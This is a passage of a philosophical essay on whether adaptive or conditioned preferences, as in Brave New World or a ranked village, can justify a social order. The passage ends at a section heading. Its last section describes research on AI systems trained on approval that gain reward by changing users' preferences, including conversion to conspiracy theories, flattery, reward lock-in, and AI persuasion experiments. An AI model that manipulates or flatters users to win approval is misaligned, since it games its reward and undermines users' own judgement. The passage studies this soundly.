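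Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society that works on similar lines. The state grows people in bottles and sorts them into five castes, from Alphas to Epsilons. It gives Epsilon embryos too little oxygen, so they grow up fit only for simple work. It uses electric shocks to make Delta babies hate books and flowers, and plays recordings to sleeping Beta children to make them glad they are Betas. The Director of the hatchery says that the secret of happiness is liking what one has to do. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's ten Controllers, says that the Epsilons' work is no sacrifice for them.

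Mond defends the system by describing an experiment on Cyprus, where the Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas and left them to govern themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 had died, the survivors unanimously petitioned the Controllers to take over again. Elsewhere, the state sends the few Alphas who do not fit in to islands. It thus gets near-unanimity partly by shaping people before they have any preferences and partly by removing those who later disagree.

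Some of the tests work better than others on this society. An Epsilon never wanted books, so he did not give up a desire as the fox did. Khader's third condition may not be met either, because the state has damaged him so badly that better circumstances might not change his mind. Nussbaum's test condemns the system most directly, since the state has deprived him of practical reason and much else. A preferentist could object to the shocks, which the babies hate, but a more skilful state could shape their preferences without shocks.

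It is tempting to answer that the conditioned person is at least better off in one way, because her satisfaction is higher. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains why preferences alone cannot establish this. He considers someone whose taste for whisky grows with how much she has already drunk. Let *w*₁ be the whisky she drank earlier, and let *w*₂ and *b*₂ be the whisky and bread she has now. Two formulas represent her present preferences equally well:

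- *U* = *w*₁*w*₂ + *b*₂
- *V* = *w*₂ + *b*₂/*w*₁

*V* is *U* divided by *w*₁, so for any fixed past the two formulas rank all combinations of whisky and bread the same way. Suppose she now has 4 units of whisky and 6 of bread. If she drank 1 unit earlier, both formulas give 10. If she drank 2, *U* rises to 14 and *V* falls to 7. Neither change shows whether the earlier drinking was good for her, because the formulas represent her preferences between whisky and bread, and she may have no preference about her past drinking.

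Like the earlier whisky, a childhood in the village's lowest rank causes a woman's preferences but is not one of the things she compares. A defender of the hierarchy could escape Broome's point by measuring feelings of contentment instead. But he would then be claiming, as Ng does, that happiness makes her life go well, not the satisfaction of her preferences.

People have preferences about what to prefer, so a preferentist could try to use those. *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, by Voorhoeve, calls them extended preferences when they cover a person's circumstances and values together. Voorhoeve's example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would then come to share bankers' values. Voorhoeve scores each life from 0, the worst Paul can imagine by his present values, to 1, the best. A score of 0.8 means Paul would accept that life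 in place of a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst.

| Paul's life | Judged as an artist | Judged as a banker |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's values | 0.8 | – |
| Successful banker with a banker's values | 0.3 | 1 |

If we judge each life by the values Paul would have while living it, banking scores higher, 1 to 0.8. But this ignores his present wish to remain someone who cares about art. If we judge both lives by his present values, art scores higher, 0.8 to 0.3, but he would no longer hold those values once he became a banker. Averaging his values over time does not help. If Paul had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, we might have to say that evening classes in art appreciation would be good for him even though he now sees no point in them.

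Voorhoeve sets aside changes due to oppression or unduly limiting circumstances, which he thinks might discredit a person's later view. The difficulty therefore remains even when nobody has done anything wrong, and a preferentist cannot solve it by excluding adaptive preferences. The latrine-clearer at thirty and the woman she would have become in the open order would judge that order by different values. If both sets of values are authentic, preferences alone do not determine which to use.

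Hare hoped to resolve conflicts between people by having the observer imagine being each of them, complete with their desires. Rabinowicz (2010), in *Utylitaryzm preferencji poprzez zmianę preferencji?*, gives the example of a lecturer who wants to cycle to work, with a strength of 4. Two students are waiting for him and want him to drive, with strengths of 3 and 2. When he imagines being each student, he is supposed to acquire their preferences about those cases, and together they outweigh his own by 5 to 4. (Rabinowicz doubts the last step, because preferences about different imagined situations do not strictly conflict.)

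The method assumes that anyone who fully understands what she would want in a situation must now want the same thing for that situation. Rabinowicz doubts this when the imagined preference seems defective. He knows that he would want to hurt people if he were a sadist, but this does not make him want to hurt people if he becomes one. Similarly, an observer can fully understand how content she would be as an Epsilon without wanting that contentment for herself. But she needs a reason for rejecting it, and the Epsilon's own preferences do not provide one.

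### Putting existing preferences first

Zinke considers a simple rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. Under this rule, we would feed Ben, redirect Ann and keep everyone out of the machine. But Zinke thinks preference utilitarians cannot justify the rule, because they value only the amount of satisfaction, not its source. The natural justification is that people should determine their own preferences, and this adds autonomy to the theory as a separate value.

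A forum essay, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, proposes changing the theory of value instead. It begins with a pill that Arneson imagined, which would replace his love of his spouse, philosophy and mountain biking with new desires and leave him more satisfied over his lifetime. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for him if he would rather keep his current attachments. It recommends "preference-affecting" views, which hold that satisfying preferences is good but creating new ones and satisfying them is neutral. These views resemble the idea that making people happy is good but creating happy people is neutral.

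This explains what is wrong with the pill and the machine, but it helps less with children. The present latrine-clearers already prefer the hierarchy, so a preference-affecting view counts their preference in its favour. Their unborn children have no preferences yet. If we count only preferences that will exist whichever order the village chooses, then neither the contentment that the hierarchy would instil in the children nor the ambitions that they would form and fulfil in the open order can count. That leaves the wants they will have in either case, such as to be free of hunger and disease. Those may be enough to decide between the two orders, but the decision would have nothing to do with rank.

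Voorhoeve suggests a public list of goods that people with different values can recognise as important, including health, leisure, wealth, and success in one's main endeavours. He would add the conditions that let people keep or develop the values they want to have. The usual objection is that a common list does not fully respect each person's own view of her good. He replies that preference-based measures cannot do so either once preferences change. Such a list gives the critic a standard that does not shift with the villagers' upbringing. By that standard, the latrine-clearers' lack of land and choice of work would count against the hierarchy, though the time they spend with their families might count in its favour.

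Showing that a preference is adaptive weakens it as evidence but does not show that the opposite preference would be correct. A girl who can't leave her village may come to love its music because she hears no other, and the music may still be good. The latrine-clearers could be right that the hierarchy suits them, even if they believe it for a bad reason. They might also learn how they came to prefer it, think it over and still prefer it, though they would be thinking with habits of mind they acquired under the hierarchy.

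## Whether critical reflection can validate a preference

A latrine-clearer who learns how she came to prefer the hierarchy, thinks it over and still prefers it has examined her preference more than most people ever examine theirs. How much weight this adds to her preference depends on the conditions under which she reflected. She may have spent one evening on it, knowing only what her landowner had told her about other villages. Or she may have had a real opportunity to reflect, with honest information, an open village willing to take her in, and the freedom to say at the well that ranks are wrong without losing her grain. Philosophers also appeal to hypothetical reflection, meaning what she would prefer if she knew every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes.

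One evening's thought shows that she is not just acting from habit, but an observer learns little from it about the open order. A real opportunity matters even for villagers who never use it, because people's contentment is more informative when they could safely object. Hypothetical reflection sets the highest standard, but since nobody has done the thinking, someone else has to estimate where it would lead, and the council and the critic will probably each estimate it in their own favour.

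The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for governing oneself into two kinds: competency conditions, which concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether a person's desires are in some sense her own. It also distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from paternalism, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves.

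Basic autonomy entitles the latrine-clearer to run her own life without officials doing it for her, but it does not make her preference a reliable guide to whether the hierarchy is good, just as the right to vote does not make anyone well informed. If a critic demands much more than basic autonomy, however, few people will qualify. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, concedes that making self-reflection central to autonomy appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can attain.

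### Standing behind a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of authenticity in 1971. On his account, people have first-order desires to do things, such as to smoke, and second-order desires about which desires to have. If a smoker wants her desire for health to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt (2005) described this as a division within consciousness, which lets us observe our feelings as if from a distance and approve or disapprove of them.

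On this account, an addict who gives in to a craving he hates is not governing himself, though one who is wholeheartedly content with his craving may be. Similarly, suppose two latrine-clearers both want to keep the ranks. One despises herself for wanting this and wishes she were braver, while the other is glad to be someone who knows her place. Only the second endorses her own preference, so the test gives an observer a reason to discount some of the village's agreement.

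Critical reflection gives no reason to discount the preferences that survive it. An upbringing that can make a girl want to clear latrines can also make her proud of wanting it, as in *Brave New World*, so her preference could survive reflection. Frankfurt accepted this implication, at least for moral responsibility. He held that if a person wholeheartedly endorses a desire, and the desire fits the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

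The idea of standing behind a desire is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can identify with a desire by merely acknowledging that it is hers, or by approving of it. Acknowledgement is too weak a standard, since an addict can acknowledge a craving he cannot control. Approval seems too strong, because people do not entirely like many of the traits that are authentically theirs.

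### Whether she would have resisted

John Christman proposed in 1991 that what matters is a person's attitude to how her desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
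3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The girl who wanted a field at fifteen had lost the wish by thirty without noticing. If she would have been angry to learn at twenty what was happening, and would have tried to keep her ambition alive, her later contentment fails the first condition. If she would have been relieved, her contentment passes the first condition but must still meet the second. If her village taught girls that questioning their rank brings bad harvests, it inhibited their reflection, so her relief would not count.

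This improves on Frankfurt's test, because the council cannot pass it just by instilling approval along with the desire. But this test relies on what the girl would have done, which could depend on accidents, such as whether she heard the news from a friend or a rival. It can also rule out good results. Someone may love playing the piano and be appalled by the cruelty of the lessons that made her a pianist. She would have resisted the lessons, but it would be odd to conclude that her love of music is not her own.

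Christman later asked whether the person would now feel alienated from the trait, meaning unable to accept it as part of her life story. This change resolves the pianist case, but it also makes the test easier for the hierarchy to pass, because a woman whose marriage, friendships and festivals all depend on her rank can hardly tell her life story without it.

Preferences that begin in infancy are even harder to validate through reflection. A two-year-old cannot examine how she is coming to revere landowners, and the adult who looks back already reveres them. To ask whether she would have resisted developing this reverence, we have to imagine her with different values, and the answer depends on which values we give her.

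### Values implanted overnight

The philosopher Alfred Mele uses stories of manipulation to argue that a person's history matters even when nothing is wrong with her present state of mind. In one story from *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025), a person has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Since the new values can include approval of her new desires, she can pass Frankfurt's test. Mele thinks she is not morally responsible for what she does that morning.

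He argues that a person is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. He was himself responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators then changed his values suddenly and radically, without his consent, so that the action attracted him.
4. As a result, he either cannot bring himself to act otherwise or could do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave him.

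These conditions concern responsibility, but the same reasoning applies to the authority of a preference. Suppose a latrine-clearer has campaigned for the open order for years, and the council's surgeon gives her a love of rank while she sleeps. When she wakes, she reflects and endorses the hierarchy without reservation. It would be absurd for the council to count her as persuaded.

The villagers in the original example, by contrast, never had earlier values to erase, so Mele's four conditions do not apply to them. Mele is careful not to require that responsible people formed their values in any particular way, only that they lack a history of the wrong kind. He considers Athena, an imaginary woman who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he thinks she could be responsible for her first action.

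An implanted belief also does not always discredit what follows. Mele imagines Phil, who helps his neighbours but believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons give him the opposite belief overnight, and the next day he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele expects that most readers would be hard to convince that Phil gets no credit for it. The kind woman's case is so disturbing because the manipulation reverses the character she had built for herself.

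Mele's argument is a good reply to anyone who says that reflective endorsement is enough whatever its source, but it does not show that growing up in the village is like having the surgery. To show that, the critic needs an objection to an upbringing that replaces no earlier preferences.

### Where the standards come from

A person needs a standard to evaluate one of her desires. If the standard is another desire, it seems to need evaluating too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself so decisively to a desire that no further question arises for her. But a question can remain open even if she decides not to ask it.

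The latrine-clearer prefers the hierarchy because she thinks it fitting for the ranks to live apart. She thinks so because the elders say so, and she trusts the elders because a person of her rank should. That last standard is a rule of the hierarchy, so she is judging the hierarchy partly by its own rules. Further reflection would not help if its standards came from the same source. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, oppression may have tainted a person's judgements about herself as much as her everyday choices.

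The critic has to be careful here, because other people shaped her standards too. She may value equality because her parents and teachers did. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* observes that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy meant creating one's values from nothing. On its account, people need only be able to assess their values critically, whatever the source. If a standard's origin were enough to discredit it, the standards of people who defend the open order would be discredited along with those of people who defend the hierarchy.

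What could distinguish the two upbringings is whether they leave people able to revise what they were taught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes accounts on which someone whose education deprived her of the ability to question her own attitudes is governed by her "programmers" and not by herself. Gerald Dworkin's early work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, likewise denied that identifying with one's motives is enough if other people have decisively influenced that identification in the wrong way. (He still had to say which ways are wrong, since teaching a child to read influences her decisively too.)

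Few upbringings are thorough enough to leave no room for criticism. The latrine-clearer has learned to defer, but she has also learned to share grain fairly among her children and to despise a neighbour who takes credit for others' work. She can apply those standards to the landowners. If she does and is still satisfied with the hierarchy, her preference has passed a test whose result the council did not fix in advance. If she understands fairness only as something that applies within a rank, and cannot imagine applying it between ranks, her reflection has not tested the hierarchy.

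Confidence matters as well as ability. Some philosophers hold that people need self-respect and trust in their own judgement to form their own point of view, and that others can destroy both. A latrine-clearer might conclude that the ranks are unjust, then dismiss her conclusion because she believes that people like her reason badly. Her final preference would then not reflect her reasoning, even though she had reasoned well.

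Stricter accounts of autonomy, including those of Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana, require independence from other people's control as well as a good process of reflection. On such accounts, the latrine-clearers could not be fully autonomous under the council, however long they reflected. A drawback is that the same standard may disqualify a nun who freely and thoughtfully chose a life of obedience. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues instead that autonomy comes from acting on one's substantive commitments, not from any procedure of rational reflection. A latrine-clearer devoted to her family and her festivals could then be autonomous without having examined either commitment. Her autonomy would be a reason to respect her, but it would no longer suggest that her preference had passed any test.

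### Advisors who know everything

If every real person's reflection is limited, one response is to imagine reflection without those limits. Ideal-advisor theories hold that what makes something good or right is that suitably idealised people would prefer or approve of it. The table lists the main versions Adler discusses, including the two impartial judges Firth and Railton describe.

| Theory | Whose attitudes count | What they determine |
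|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any fully informed, imaginative, disinterested and consistent observer | Whether an act is right |
| Railton, on a person's good | The person herself, with full information and flawless reasoning | What is good for her |
| Railton, on morality | People in general, fully informed and impartial | Whether something is wrong |
| Smith | All fully rational people | What anyone has reason to do |
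| Brandt | All people with rational desires | Which moral code tells right from wrong |

Call the latrine-clearer A and her fully informed counterpart A+. On Railton's theory, A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were going to be in A's circumstances, rather than what A+ would want for herself. A+ has no use for a book on drainage, since she already knows everything in it, but she might well want A to read it.

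Richard Brandt's version is closer to something people could do. He calls a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly pictures the relevant information as vividly as she can. A latrine-clearer who feared the open order because she had heard that its people starve would lose that fear after picturing their full granaries often enough. But a love of deference that she acquired at three might survive the same process, and it would then count as rational.

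These theories appeal to someone who wants to criticise the village without imposing foreign values on it. They allow the latrine-clearer to be wrong about the hierarchy, because her actual preferences may differ from her idealised ones. They also use a standard she is likely to care about, since most people would be moved by learning what they would want if they were calm and well informed. If her idealised preference were for the open order, a critic could challenge her actual preference from her own point of view, or at least from one she could recognise.

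### No view of every life

A+ has to compare the life of a latrine-clearer under the hierarchy with, say, the life of a smallholder in the open order. Sobel thinks that constructing a person's well-being from her preferences makes sense only if some such ideal standpoint exists. In an earlier article, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that there may be no such standpoint. Connie Rosati raised related doubts in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995).

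Sobel considers several ways the advisor might learn about the lives. She could read reports, but a description of thirty years of festivals may not convey what they mean to someone who has known nothing else. She could live the lives one after another, but then the first would affect how she experienced the second. If she had been a smallholder first, she could not experience the hierarchy the way a woman who has never imagined owning land does, because part of what that life is like depends on not knowing the alternatives.

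The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have to judge every life with a single set of sensibilities. If she has a smallholder's pride, she may wince at the memory of bowing to a landowner, although she felt only peace when she did it. If she has a latrine-clearer's humility, she may be embarrassed to remember arguing in council.

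Rosati objects that what a person notices in a life, and how it affects her, depends on her character. To understand many different lives from the inside, the advisor would therefore have to take on many different characters, some of which cannot be combined. An advisor who managed this might have changed so much that the latrine-clearer would have no more reason to follow the advisor's preferences than a stranger's.

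The same problem arose for Voorhoeve's artist, who judged banking differently depending on whose values he used. Full information does not solve it, because the same information looks different under each set of values. Moral versions of the theory also have this problem if the advisor must know how well everyone's life goes before she can judge a society impartially.

These objections are much weaker when applied to ordinary advice. A woman who spent twenty years in the village and twenty in an open town has not experienced every possible life, and her second home has affected her memories of the first. She still knows things about both that the villagers do not, and they would be sensible to listen to her. But her opinion would only be fallible evidence about which order is better, and could not itself make one better than the other.

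### When ideal advisors disagree

Michael Smith thinks that fully rational people would all want the same things to happen in any given circumstances. In his view, a rational desire has a justification that others could recognise as one. So if two fully informed people knew that they disagreed and that both were reasoning well, their desires could not both be rational.

Adler replies that this works only if people are not allowed to refer to themselves when they justify a preference. One person can prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the values she grew up with, another can prefer modern painting for the same reason, and each can understand the other perfectly. Impartiality does not remove such differences. Adler imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own place in society and still favours much higher taxes for the sake of equality, because egalitarianism fits the deepest values she and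 her parents have always held. A fully informed and impartial landowner could defend social ranks in the same way. Smith can insist that rationality excludes such reasons, but many economists and philosophers take rationality to require only that preferences be consistent.

Suppose, then, that the advisors can disagree. Adler asks how their moral preferences could determine which states are better. He allows advisors to leave some states unranked, and imposes these conditions:

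- Weak Pareto: if every advisor strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is better.
- Intermediate Pareto: if every advisor weakly prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is at least as good.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which advisor has which ranking.
- Independence: how two states compare depends only on how the advisors rank those two.
- Universal domain: the advisors may have any combination of rankings.

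He proves that if there are more than two states, exactly one rule meets all these conditions. He calls it the Unanimity Rule. Under this rule, one state is at least as good as another if and only if every advisor weakly prefers it. It is better if, in addition, at least one advisor strictly prefers it. If two advisors have opposite strict preferences, the states are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

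The rule cannot settle disagreements between two advisors, Ana and Ben. Suppose it made *x* at least as good as *y* when one of them prefers *x* and the other prefers *y*. By anonymity, it would not matter which of them preferred *x*. The table lists three possible pairs of rankings, with each ranking ordered from best to worst.

| Case | Ana | Ben | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*, *y*, *z* | *y*, *z*, *x* | *x* is better than *z* |
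| 2 | *y*, *x*, *z* | *z*, *y*, *x* | *y* is better than *z* |
| 3 | *y*, *z*, *x* | *z*, *x*, *y* | *y* is better than *x* |

1. In case 1 they are split over *x* and *y*, so *x* is at least as good as *y*. Both prefer *y* to *z*, so *y* is better than *z*. Hence *x* is better than *z*, although Ben prefers *z*. By independence and anonymity, *x* must be better than *z* whenever the two are split over them.
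2. In case 2 they are split over *x* and *z*, so *x* is better than *z*. Both prefer *y* to *x*. Hence *y* is better than *z*, and must be whenever they are split over those two.
3. In case 3 they are split over *y* and *z*, so *y* is better than *z*. Both prefer *z* to *x*. Hence *y* is better than *x*. But they are split over *x* and *y*, and we assumed that *x* is then at least as good as *y*.

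The assumption leads to a contradiction, so the rule has to leave *x* and *y* unranked whenever Ana and Ben have opposite preferences about them.

With more advisors, we could use majority voting, but majority preferences can form a circle. If three advisors have the rankings *x*, *y*, *z*; *y*, *z*, *x*; and *z*, *x*, *y*, majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Adler notes that majority voting can work if the advisors' possible disagreements are limited enough. But it fails if we also require the same pattern of preferences to lead to the same pattern of goodness whatever the options are, and if some sets of options of each size allow unlimited disagreement.

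Someone could give up independence and let the comparison of two states depend on a third, as Chang did in his theory of fairness. Adler finds it odd that the truth of "*x* is better than *y*" would depend on what else is available, but he admits that the Unanimity Rule may leave so much unranked that this oddity is worth accepting. He is more doubtful about weighing how strongly each advisor feels. People say that a headache cure would make a bigger difference to Ron's life than a television, but nobody says that giving to one charity would bring him more moral satisfaction than giving to another.

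So even people who started out distrusting unanimity end up using it as a standard of what is better. The agreement it requires is very different from the villagers', because the advisors are rational and well informed, and they express impartial moral preferences rather than their tastes or interests. They may also include everyone alive, since Smith, Firth and Railton all meant their theories to hold for people in general. A relativist could restrict the advisors to the village, but would then have to accept the hierarchy as better for that society if all the villagers' idealised moral preferences favoured it.

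On an ideal-advisor theory, moral goodness consists in what the advisors prefer, so they cannot all be mistaken. Adler points out that this holds only if such a theory is true. If moral facts depend on something else, such as God's ranking, even a unanimous group of ideal people could get them wrong, though their agreement would still be excellent evidence of what those facts are.

Under the Unanimity Rule, a single dissenter can defeat the critic's argument. If the idealised preferences of every living person favour the open order, except those of one landowner whose deepest values favour rank, then the open order is not better than the hierarchy. The critic can exclude the landowner by adding to the definition of rationality that no rational person values hereditary rank, but her conclusion would then come from that addition, and the advisors would be unnecessary.

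### What deliberation does to opinions

Although nobody can consult ideal advisors, researchers can give ordinary people more information and time than they usually have. In September 2019, the project America in One Room brought 523 registered voters, chosen to represent the American electorate, to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. They received balanced briefing papers on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, discussed them in small moderated groups, and put questions to experts. The organisers gave the same survey to the participants and to a control group who had stayed at home.

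The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Many of the changes in opinion were large. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving children government-funded "baby bonds" fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less.

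In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that participants voted differently from the control group about a year after the weekend event. They attribute the difference to a lasting increase in political engagement. But people can stay engaged in politics while drifting back to their old views on particular policies, such as baby bonds.

Other discussions have pushed people further apart. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, describe an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Residents of Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three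 subjects, and members of each group disagreed less with one another.

If those questions have better and worse answers along a scale from liberal to conservative, the groups in the two cities cannot both have moved towards the better ones. In at least one city, people reflected, changed their minds, became more united and ended up further from the truth. The Dallas event had safeguards that the Colorado groups lacked, including a mixed membership, moderators and balanced briefings, so its results deserve more trust. Even so, moving towards the other party is an improvement only if that party was nearer the truth or had reasons that the participants had overlooked. Tests of factual knowledge can show that people learned something, but not that they then gave the facts the right moral weight.

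A discussion among the villagers could easily resemble the Colorado groups, since everybody would arrive with the same opinion. They would also have unequal standing. In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (2019), Ramya Parthasarathy, Vijayendra Rao and Nethra Palaniswamy analysed transcripts of village assemblies in southern India, where citizens can question officials in public. They found that the meetings were more than empty talk, but that women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or receive a relevant answer. Reserving council leadership for women did little to make women speak more, but made officials more likely to respond to them.

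A fair test of the villagers' preference would have to go further. It might last a year, with visitors from open villages, private discussions within the lowest rank, a secret ballot, guaranteed grain for anyone who spoke against the council, and land elsewhere for anyone who wanted to leave. If the latrine-clearers still preferred the hierarchy after that, their preference would be much better evidence than it is now. But the council forbids the lowest rank to speak in its meetings or to own land, so it would have to suspend part of the hierarchy to find out whether the lowest rank endorses it. Somebody would also have to choose the visitors, write the briefings and decide when the villagers had thought for long enough, and each of these decisions could change what the villagers preferred.

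## AI systems that change the preferences they serve

Whoever organised a year of reflection for the villagers would influence them through a few briefings and visitors. An AI system that talked to them every day could influence them far more. Developers often train such systems to win users' approval, and a system can win it by serving users better or by changing what they approve of.

Users' approval of a system is evidence that it serves them well only to the extent that they would have objected to bad service. Suppose that 90% of users approve of a system that serves them well, and 30% approve of one that serves them badly. An inspector thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad. If a randomly chosen user approves of it, she should become 75% confident that it is good. But if a bad system can change its users until 90% of them approve as well, she should stay at 50%, even if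 she meets a thousand satisfied users.

The latrine-clearers' contentment is weak evidence that the hierarchy is acceptable, for much the same reason. But developers train an AI system on approval roughly by trying thousands of small variations and keeping the ones that please people most, and nobody designed the hierarchy that way.

### A model with changeable preferences

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this problem mathematically. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, developers give a system numerical rewards for its actions and adjust the system towards behaviour that earns the highest total. The standard model of this process contains states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and one fixed reward function.

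Carroll and colleagues add "cognitive states", written θ, which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may score the same action differently in different states. Actions can change θ as well as the world. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

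In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores seeing the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at 100. If the system's reward is whatever Bob feels at the time, converting him produces a net gain from the third conspiracy theory onwards. Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while afterwards he would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing.

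Developers who treat preferences as fixed still face this ambiguity, because everyone who gives a score does so in a particular frame of mind. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which choose the next video or article, effectively use people's preferences at each moment because they count clicks as they come in. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished replies, which is closer to using the preferences people have after the system has influenced them. This method can therefore reward flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient facts.

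### Two years of violin lessons

Suppose Ana is learning the violin. Each year for two years, a system can fill her evenings with lessons, fill them with short videos, or leave her alone. Only a year of videos would change her tastes. The table shows how she would value a year of each option.

| | First preferences | Altered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 6 | 1 |
| Left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Videos | 3 | 10 |

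The best policy over two years depends on which preferences we use to judge it.

| Policy for both years | Preferences held each year | First preferences | Second-year preferences | Both sets, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 12 | (12 + 2)/2 = 7 |
| Left alone | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | 10 | (10 + 10)/2 = 10 |
| Videos | 3 + 10 = 13 | 6 | 20 | (6 + 20)/2 = 13 |

If developers train the system on the ratings Ana gives each year, it will play videos. Her ratings for videos are 3 points lower than for lessons in the first year but 4 points higher in the second, because she has become easier to please. She ends up satisfied and gives the system a higher rating than she would ever have given it for lessons.

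Ana's earlier preferences favour lessons. But if she had started with the altered preferences, judging by them would keep her watching videos even if she later lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A system that judges by earlier preferences can still influence people. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his earlier preferences would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him at it.

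Her later preferences favour videos by a wide margin. Judging by later preferences gives a system the most freedom to change people, because it ignores any objections they had beforehand. Bob's system would gain by converting him even if it could show him only one conspiracy theory, since he would judge it as a believer.

We could instead use a timeless standard, which ignores when Ana holds a preference. The last column weights both sets of preferences equally, which seems impartial between the two Anas. But the Ana who loves videos will exist only if the system creates her, so the system can make its choice rank higher under this standard by creating preferences that favor it. Another timeless standard uses a single privileged set of preferences, perhaps those of a fully informed Ana. But someone must choose that set, and well-informed advisors with different values may disagree about it.

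All but one of these comparisons also assume that a score of 10 from the altered Ana means more than a score of 6 from the original. Preferences alone cannot establish this, as Broome's example of the whisky drinker showed. If we halve all the altered scores, Ana's rankings stay the same, but the total for two years of videos becomes 3 + 5 = 8, which is less than the total for lessons. A system trained on star ratings or viewing time still adds these scores together.

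Shortening the period over which a system plans would help in Ana's case. If it considered only one year at a time, it would choose lessons, because 6 is more than 3. But misleading headlines win clicks today and lose readers' trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid them. Flattery can win approval within a single reply. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases where a person can change only once and permanently, a system that adds up momentary rewards and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if it leads to higher average rewards.

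### What conversations with AI do to opinions

The model shows that a system can gain by changing people, but not how easily it can change them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

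Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation. AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Coaching the debaters on what the AI would have said narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

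The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it said more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

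Another experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated them a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

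So only a small part of the conversations' effect on people's attitudes lasted. Even that part may not be a change in preference, because whether people agree with a policy also depends on what they think it would do. The researchers had also told the systems to persuade, so the experiments show what the systems can do, but not whether training on approval makes them do it. An assistant that someone uses every day for years might have a larger effect, or the person might stop paying attention to it.

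A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found a more durable effect. Short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months, which presumably did them good.

### Answers that change without persuasion

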